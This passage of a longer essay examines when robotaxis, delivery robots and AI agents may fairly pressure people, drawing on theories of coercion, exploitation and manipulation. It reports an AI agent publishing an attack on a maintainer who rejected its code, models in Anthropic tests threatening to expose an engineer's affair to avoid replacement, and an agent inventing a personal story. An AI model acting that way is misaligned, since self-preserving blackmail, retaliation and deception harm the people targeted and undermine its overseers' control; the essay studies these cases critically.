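The 75% is an informed guess, since nobody has verified the operator's story. If the story is true, the operator asked only for persistence, and the agent chose the means. The dial in the dice experiments similarly let people benefit from lies they never had to request. The agent later published an apology. Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down, and its account then became inactive.

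### Tests in which models threatened people

Anthropic had already seen models make more calculated threats in tests. In *Agentic Misalignment*, Willison quotes the company's 2025 report on its Claude 4 models. Testers gave Claude Opus 4 access to emails implying that another system would soon replace it and that the engineer responsible was having an affair. The model often threatened to reveal the affair if the replacement went ahead.

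Anthropic then tested 16 leading models from several developers in fictional companies, giving them harmless business goals and letting them send emails without approval. In at least some cases, models from every developer took harmful actions against the company when that was the only way to avoid being replaced or achieve their goal. beSpacific's *Agentic Misalignment* reprints the main findings.

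These threats fit the game of chicken better than the matplotlib attack does. The engineer could avoid exposure by cancelling the replacement, so the more the engineer feared exposure, the stronger the model's position. The model also had no right to use the information this way, because it had access to the emails only to do its job.

An obvious objection is that the scenarios were contrived. The testers supplied a secret, a motive and a deadline, and left few options other than a threat. A model might treat these clues as part of a story in which blackmail is expected to come next. This is a good reason not to treat the results as an estimate of how often models threaten people at work, but a weaker reason to dismiss them, since a company that gives agents access to its email wants them to behave well even in unusual situations. If Shambaugh's favoured explanation is right, the matplotlib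 incident also shows that an agent can turn on someone who blocks its work without a researcher setting up the situation.

Repeating the affair scenario on later models has limited value because it is now famous, so developers can train against it and a model may recognise it. A newer model that makes no threats there may have learned not to coerce people, or may have learned only how to behave in that scenario. A better test would use unfamiliar secrets, provide legitimate ways to object, and include people the model doesn't work for, such as a rival bidder or a volunteer who rejects its code.

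### What Anthropic asks of Claude

Anthropic's 2026 constitution for Claude sets out how the company wants its models to behave and guides their training. Amanda Askell wrote most of it, and Joe Carlsmith wrote significant parts. They list being honest, acting on good values and not undermining human oversight of AI among Claude's priorities.

Its honesty rule also covers people on the other side of a negotiation. *Claude's Constitution is an excellent guide for humans too* quotes a passage stating that Claude should basically never lie to or actively deceive "anyone it's interacting with", though it may keep its opinions to itself. In the bicycle example, Claude could offer $430 and decline to reveal its limit, but it could not falsely claim that $430 was the most it could pay, or invent another seller. Many human negotiators would consider lying about their limit a normal part of haggling.

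The constitution is less clear about whether Claude may hold at $430 because it has noticed that the seller is anxious. Doing so involves no lie, but the constitution treats it as a warning sign of manipulation if a person would be upset to learn how Claude had influenced them, and the seller probably would be. If this were a strict rule, it would forbid a good deal of ordinary bargaining, since most sellers would be annoyed to learn that a buyer would have paid more. As a warning sign, it gives Claude a reason to reconsider targeting someone's fear.

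When users' interests conflict with other people's wellbeing, the constitution compares Claude to a contractor who builds what clients want but follows the safety codes that protect others. It also generally holds Claude to a higher standard for things it does without being asked. An attack like the one on Shambaugh would violate both standards, particularly if nobody had requested it.

Anthropic acknowledges in *Claude's Constitution* that the model's behaviour might not always match these ideals. One agent in Project Deal told another that it had been busy moving into a new home. Anthropic suspects it was imitating a human online. The remark was harmless there, but a made-up personal story is also a good way to win sympathy when negotiating a price.

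The constitution applies only to Anthropic's models, and a person dealing with an agent may not know which model it runs on. MJ Rathbun's operator switched between models from several companies so that no one company could see everything the agent was doing. The agent's own personality file included a rule against being an asshole or leaking private information, followed by the line "Everything else is fair game."

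## What separates fair assertiveness from wrongful pressure

MJ Rathbun's personality file ruled out almost nothing. A company that wants a stricter rule for its machines has to decide when it is wrong for them to press people. Pressing people here means acting so that they must yield or risk a clash. The eight cases differ in several ways that might matter to that decision.

| Case | What is contested | Who had the prior claim | Who suffers if nobody yields | Real threat or bluff | Can the person tell? | Picked out for caution? | Who gains |
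|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Car that cuts in** | Space in a lane | Driver already there | People in both cars | Real | Yes, if looking | Possibly, if it nudges first | Its passengers |
| **Vehicle that might not stop** | Crossing point | Depends on the crossing | Mostly the pedestrian | Real in the model, mostly a bluff in the trial | Only that it might not stop | No | Its passengers |
| **Car that punishes bullies** | One-lane bridge | Whoever starts closer | Both lose time | Real | Yes, after one round | No, only for pushing in | The car, if bullying stops |
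| **Edging through a crowd** | Street space | Disputed | People who can't move | Real only if the car may touch them | Not everyone | Possibly, by prediction | Its passengers |
| **Assertive robotaxi or driving mode** | Turns, gaps, crosswalks | Often the other person | Pedestrians most | Unclear | Not which style is on | No evidence of it | Passengers, owner, company |
| **Delivery robot at a lift** | Place in the lift | Person who called it | Both lose time | Real but mild | Yes, after a warning | No | Operator and customer |
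| **Program that extorts** | Points or money | Nobody | Both earn less | Real | Only after many rounds | No | Its owner |
| **Agent that bargains** | Price | Nobody | Whoever needs the deal more | Either | Often not | Yes, if it detects anxiety | Its user |

No single column separates the fair cases from the unfair ones. The car that cuts in and the car that punishes bullies both openly make a real threat, but the second leaves patient drivers alone. The delivery robot can't injure anyone, but it takes a place in the lift from the person who called it. Philosophers have long argued over when threats, hard bargains and hidden influence are wrong, and their answers suggest that some columns matter more than others.

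### Threats and what a person could expect

Most modern accounts of coercion build on a 1969 article by the philosopher Robert Nozick, or argue with it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* gives a simplified version, in which P coerces Q if:

- P aims to keep Q from doing something.
- P tells Q that if Q does it, P will bring about a consequence that makes doing it less attractive than not doing it.
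- Q finds this credible.
- Q doesn't do it, partly to make that consequence less likely.

A car rolling towards a crosswalk can do all this without words, if movement counts as telling. The attack on Scott Shambaugh does not qualify, because no threat preceded it and he did not give in. In *Coercion*, another encyclopedia entry, Kiener reports that most theorists agree with Nozick that coercion has to succeed, though many others treat it as a technique that can fail.

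An ordinary sales offer has the same form as a threat, since the seller will withhold the goods unless the customer pays. Nozick separated the two by asking whether refusing would leave the person worse off than in the "normal or natural or expected course of events". But "expected" can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In Nozick's example, a slave owner who beats a slave every day proposes to skip a beating in return for a service. This is an offer compared with an ordinary day, but a threat compared with how people ought to treat each other. When the two standards conflict, Nozick used the one that the recipient would prefer.

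Two of the traffic cases show the trouble with this. Suppose most robotaxis drive past people waiting at a marked crosswalk. A pedestrian who meets another one that does so is no worse off than usual, so by the statistical standard the car doesn't threaten her. By the moral standard it does, because she had the right of way. She would prefer the moral standard, so Nozick's rule gives the right answer here.

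At the one-lane bridge, a driver who has always pushed past submissive cars meets one that takes its turn. The driver is worse off than usual but has lost nothing they had a claim to. Nozick's rule applies whichever standard the driver prefers. This driver would prefer the statistical one, which compares the outcome with what usually happens, so under the rule the car is making a threat by taking its turn. The rule shouldn't defer to the driver's preference when the driver is a bully.

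The statistical standard has a worse defect when one company runs thousands of cars. If its fleet pressures people often enough, they will come to expect it, and the pressure would no longer count as a threat under that standard.

Alan Wertheimer's moralised test avoids both problems. A proposal coerces someone if refusing would leave them worse off than they ought to be and they have no reasonable choice but to give in. By this test, the pedestrian at the crosswalk is coerced but the bully isn't, because refusing wouldn't leave the bully worse off than they ought to be. Kiener notes that other philosophers reject moralised tests, because a police officer who says "drop the gun" seems to coerce as much as a robber does. These philosophers could say that the car at the bridge coerces the bully with good reason. Either way, whether the car acts wrongly depends on who had a claim to the bridge,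 which a definition of coercion can't settle.

Anderson, in *On the Immorality of Threatening*, disputes the idea that a threat is wrong only because the threatened act would be, so a bluff may be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Anderson argues that a credible bluff to do harm is likely to be more wrong than a deliberately false warning about some other danger, and wrong in a different way. By that reasoning, a company that kept people off a street with false signs about falling masonry would wrong them less than one that let them believe its cars might run them over. Anderson (2010), in *The Enforcement Approach to Coercion*, also criticises the habit of treating coercion as pressure on someone's will. Kiener summarises the alternative as the use of a large difference in power to limit what another person can do. A car has that power over a pedestrian, whereas a cleaning robot waiting at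 a door has very little.

### Unfair advantage when both sides gain

The bicycle seller can refuse $430 and keep the bicycle, so the dealer's agent does not coerce the seller, though it might still exploit them. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Exploitation* (2001) defines exploitation as taking unfair advantage of someone, which is narrower than making use of their caution. Wertheimer's example is a hiker lost in the desert who pays $1,000 for a bottle of water. The hiker is better off than without the sale, but worse off than if the price had been fair.

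Defining a fair sale as an even split of the gains doesn't explain what is wrong in the desert. The hiker's life is worth far more to the hiker than $1,000 is to the seller, so by that measure the hiker got the better of the deal. Wertheimer instead judged fairness by the price a competitive market would set. The philosopher John Locke had reached a similar view in the 17th century. He thought a merchant could charge more for corn in a town near famine, because that was the going rate there, but could not charge the captain of a ship in distress £5,000 for a £100 anchor.

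Two dealers' agents might each buy a bicycle for $430 from a seller who would have taken $400. One agent offers everybody $430, about what such bicycles sell for. The other normally pays $450 but offers $430 when a seller's messages sound anxious. Both sellers gain $30 and neither agent lies, but on Wertheimer's account only the second agent takes unfair advantage, because it uses the seller's anxiety to pay $20 less than it normally would.

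This is a good test as long as there is a going rate. If every dealer used an agent that set a personal price for each seller, there might be no common price to compare with.

A person who yields on a road usually loses time and gets nothing in return. So whether a car exploits a pedestrian who waits for it depends again on whether she had a claim to go first.

Another question in the encyclopedia is whether someone can exploit another person by mistake. A company comes close to this if its software learned from driving logs to edge towards drivers who brake. Nobody planned the tactic, but the company's passengers benefit every time the software uses it. Ignorance is a fair excuse until the company measures who is braking, which it has good reason to do.

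### Influence that people can't see

Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, describe manipulation along four axes:

- **Incentives.** Changing what people do or believe raises the reward the system receives in training.
- **Intent.** The system behaves as if it were planning that influence. This is a claim about its behaviour, not about a mind.
- **Covertness.** People don't know how the system is trying to change them.
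- **Harm.** People end up worse off than they would have been otherwise.

The planner that cuts in and the car that swerves with exaggerated urgency are alike on three of these. Both earn more reward when a driver makes room, plan for that, and delay the driver. They differ in covertness, because the driver can see a car cutting in but misreads the swerve as a sign that the car needs the lane. Carroll and colleagues would call the swerve manipulation. They count an influence as persuasion if the person knows about it and meaningfully agrees to it, and as coercion if the person knows about it but doesn't agree, so cutting in falls under coercion.

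The distinction is less clear when a car edges toward several drivers and then cuts in ahead of the one who slows. That driver sees the car moving over but doesn't see that it picked them because they slowed. Carroll and colleagues leave open how much a person has to know about a system before its influence stops being covert. In this case, knowing why the car chose them seems at least as important for the driver as knowing that it is moving over.

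They also discuss a test for intent that would suit driving software. An engineer could change the simulated drivers so that they no longer brake when a car edges towards them. If the car then stops edging over, it was probably doing so to make them brake. If it carries on, the movement may have had another purpose, such as seeing past a truck.

Harm is harder to measure because it depends on what you compare the outcome with. Every car harms a pedestrian compared with an empty road, but a fairly pushy robotaxi may leave her better off than the average human driver would. Some definitions avoid this problem by leaving harm out. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering a user towards an objective hidden from them. That covers "Therapist 2.0", which listened to extract value, even if the other side got a reasonable deal.

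### When telling people is not enough

Berzuk, Corcoran and colleagues (2025) argue in *Knowledge Isn't Power* that disclosing how social robots influence people does not secure informed consent to that influence. These robots use humanlike signals such as smiles and hesitation. People expect both sides of an encounter to be vulnerable to each other, but a robot can influence a person's feelings without having any of its own. Knowing this does not stop people from reacting. In one experiment the paper cites, participants knew they could quit a dull task at any time, but almost half obeyed a robot that urged them to continue whenever they tried to stop.

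Disclosure has a further problem in a game of chicken, because telling people what a machine will do can itself be the commitment that makes them yield. In the lift study, people who had read that the robot might not give way let it go first more often. The disclosure informed them but reduced their choice. A car's signal that it won't stop does the same to a pedestrian, whereas a signal that it is about to stop informs her and leaves her free to cross.

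Andriella, Rezzani and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Personalisation*, suggest judging a robot's influence by whose interests it serves. The influence may be acceptable if it serves the person's own goals, is transparent and leaves room for informed refusal. Many health robots could meet these conditions. Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Designing Persuasive Social Robots for Health Behavior Change*, reviewed 39 studies of robots that promote exercise, healthier eating and similar habits, including one that tells people it would be a good idea to drink some water. The lift robot that mentions the cooling food is just as open about its purpose, but it serves whoever ordered the food rather than the person it is trying to influence.

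This test works well between a robot and its user but badly between strangers. A car that takes its own turn at a four-way stop serves its passenger, not the driver who waits, so it would also fail the test. People who share a road rarely serve each other's goals, which is why they need rules about who goes first.

### The case for letting machines press

Human drivers routinely press each other by nosing into queues and creeping out of side streets, and few would get through a city at rush hour otherwise. It seems perverse to allow this for a tired person with a blind spot and forbid it for a machine that measures the gap and brakes sooner. *Principles and Reasons Behind Automated Vehicle Decisions in Ethically Ambiguous Everyday Scenarios* (2025), which sorts experts' reasons for how automated vehicles should behave, lists avoiding over-caution that disrupts traffic as one of those reasons.

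The best reply is that society tolerates pushy human drivers largely because nobody can stop them, which is a poor reason to build pushiness into a product. The same experts also wanted driving to be courteous and non-threatening, and road users to be treated equally.

Pressing may also reduce total delay. Suppose a fleet has a million encounters a day, and in each it moves two seconds from a pedestrian to a car. That shifts about 556 hours every day. Whether anyone is better off overall depends on what each side would have lost:

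- If the car carries one passenger, who gains exactly the two seconds that the pedestrian loses, it is only a transfer.
- If the car is empty and nobody is waiting for it, no person gains the time and the 556 hours are simply lost.
- If stopping and pulling away again would have cost the passenger five seconds, each encounter saves three seconds overall, or about 833 hours a day.
- If the vehicle is a bus with 30 people on board, two seconds from one pedestrian saves the passengers a minute between them.

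So the argument is strong for full buses and vehicles that are slow to restart, and weak for a robotaxi on its way to its next fare. If a company adds up the seconds its passengers save to show a benefit, it also has to add up the seconds pedestrians lose, even if neither group would miss two seconds. It has to count crashes as well. At the rate assumed in the earlier fleet example, one crash per 10 million attempts, this fleet would cause about 36 a year.

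The third argument is that a car that always yields helps nobody, because its passengers go back to driving themselves, which puts more human drivers on the road, and everybody else learns to push in front of it. Changing Lanes' *Robotaxis Have a Bullying Problem* warns that a city which accepts this will get "paralysis cosplaying as people-first planning". It considers having robotaxis record offenders for automatic fines, which would replace danger as the deterrent, but predicts that no Western city will do it. The way people drive around automated cars may also make roads less safe. One of the field studies in *Cut-In Gap Acceptance Toward Autonomous vs. Human-Driven Vehicles* found more volatile driving behind automated cars, and another found more variable speeds.

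This is a good argument against always yielding, but a car can avoid pressuring people and still go promptly when it is its turn. The paralysis is also a prediction, and nothing close to it happened in the European minibus trials.

The strongest argument for permission is that people without the right of way lose nothing they had a claim to when they yield. Someone who steps out against a red light and steps back because a car is coming still has everything the rules entitle her to. If this were exploitation, every green light would be exploitative too, because it relies on the caution of the people facing the red one. Under Wertheimer's test of coercion, the car's approach is not a wrongful threat as long as she has time to step back.

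One reply is that a right of way settles who should go first, but not what a driver may do to someone who goes anyway, perhaps because she is confused or helping a casualty. Another is that the rules themselves may favour whoever had more influence when they were written. *The car made pedestrians second-class citizens*, a newspaper opinion piece, recounts how walkers, vendors and playing children shared American streets until the motor industry coined the term "jaywalker" in the 1920s and lobbied to make roads mainly a space for vehicles. The account is partisan, and an unfair history does not entitle anyone to ignore a red light today. But that history does count against giving machines new priority on the ground that people on foot are in their way.

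### The case against

A driver who plays chicken shares the danger, at least a little. An empty delivery robot has no one inside to be hurt, and its owner can lose only money. Ordinary road manners depend partly on the restraint that shared danger creates, so Berzuk and colleagues' point about mutual vulnerability applies more strongly to collisions than to smiles. The best reply is that companies have a great deal to lose, as Waymo found when California barred it from freeways. But a company that only makes people wait risks almost nothing, so the objection still holds for that kind of pressure.

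One policy also governs a whole fleet. A rude driver inconveniences a few dozen people a day, and the next driver may be kinder. But if every robotaxi in a city makes the same choice at a crossing, the people who cross there lose time every day. Someone delayed two seconds five times a day loses about an hour a year. On the other hand, a single policy is easier to inspect and correct than the habits of a million drivers, and one update can fix it overnight. This advantage depends on someone outside the company being able to see the policy.

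Bystanders also never agreed to deal with these agents. *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* (2025) argues that an AI assistant that refuses to order meat does not coerce its user, provided the user can freely switch to another assistant or go to the shop. The bicycle seller can often go elsewhere too, but a pedestrian can't choose which company's robotaxi is at the crossing. Berzuk and colleagues point out that tort law, which covers the care people owe each other without a contract, exists to protect those who have not consented.

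Pedestrians don't individually consent to human drivers either, and a city could not function if each of them had a veto, so public rules have to replace individual agreement. This answer is enough when a legislature or regulator has considered the question, but not when a product team has decided it.

The burden of yielding also falls on frail people. *Ethics-Aware Safe Reinforcement Learning for Rare-Event Risk Control in Interactive Urban Driving* (2025) notes that pedestrians and cyclists suffer a disproportionate share of severe injuries and deaths, and cites a US figure of 7,522 pedestrian deaths. People who walk slowly or fear a fall have the most reason to yield, so a machine that gains from caution will gain most from them. Defenders of assertive robotaxis can reply that frail people ride in them too, including blind and elderly people who can't drive, and lose time whenever the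 car gives way.

But a car can also take on some of the risk itself. *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (2026) compared a planner that minimised only the car's own risk with one that also counted risk from other road users' points of view. With the second planner, the car accepted 7.5% to 8.7% more risk for itself and cut every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. These are percentages of different starting risks, so they don't show by themselves that total harm fell, but they do show that a car can protect others without adding very much to its passengers' risk.

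Finally, assertiveness may escalate, because other companies have a reason to match the first assertive fleet and the people around it may fight back. In the online part of their driving study, Sagheb and colleagues found that people passed the automated car significantly more often by the end than at the start (p < 0.001), which suggests that people can learn to push back under pressure. A common limit would stop the race between companies without banning assertiveness, so the companies most eager to be "confidently assertive" should want a regulator to set one.

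### Four candidate rules

A company or regulator could adopt one of four rules: never press, press only with the right of way, press only those who press first, or press only where no one can be injured. Bargaining has no right of way, so the closest equivalent is a right to do what you threaten. The table shows what each rule would allow.

| | Never press | Only with right of way | Only those who press first | Only where no injury is possible |
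|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Cutting in ahead of a patient driver** | No | No | No | No |
| **A small chance of not stopping** | No | Where the vehicle has priority | Against people who push in | No |
| **Blocking the bridge to punish a bully** | No | Only on the car's own turn | Yes | Only in the game |
| **Edging through a crowd** | No | Often | If people block it on purpose | No |
| **Driving past someone at a marked crosswalk** | No | No | No | No |
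| **Taking the lift from the person who called it** | No | No | No | Yes |
| **Extorting a cooperative partner** | No | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Refusing to pay more than $430** | No | Yes | No | Yes |

The rule *never press* protects everyone who is cautious and is easy to check. A car following it can still take a turn that nobody contests, but it must give way whenever somebody does, and most drivers who faced such a car at the bridge took advantage of this. The rule is plainly wrong for bargaining, because an agent that can never hold firm is no use to the person it represents.

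*Press only with the right of way* fits most people's sense of fairness. It stops cars from cutting in and robots from jumping queues, but lets a car press ahead when it has priority. However, it would also let that car edge towards people gathered around a casualty, and even take a small chance of running somebody over. Nor does it rule out blackmail. Kiener explains that a person may have every right to report a crime to the police and still act wrongly by threatening to do so unless the offender enrols in a clinical trial, because the report, though legitimate in itself, should not be tied to that demand.

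The rule *press only those who press first* protects timid people. It allows tit-for-tat and forbids Press and Dyson's extorter, which sometimes defects after both players have cooperated. But the machine has to identify who pressed first, which is hard at a crowded merge. A car that can't detect an injured person in the road may treat the people helping as bullies. The AI agent MJ Rathbun treated a maintainer's refusal as an attack. A workable version of the rule would have to state that saying no, standing still and being slow do not count as pressing.

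The safest rule for vehicles is to press only where no injury is possible, which for anything moving at road speed means almost never pressing. For slower machines, the rule permits too much. It would let the delivery robot take every lift and the agent threaten to expose an affair, because neither act causes physical injury. Even on the pavement, a robot that can't hurt anyone itself may force a wheelchair user into the road.

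Combining this rule with the right-of-way rule closes several of these gaps. A car could then insist on its turn only by means that cannot hurt anyone, such as waiting in plain view or sounding the horn. A delivery robot could ask for the lift but not take it from the person who called it. Blackmail would still need a separate ban, and the combined rules don't settle who goes first where nobody has priority, as in an open square. There the machine would have to wait for a gap or ask.
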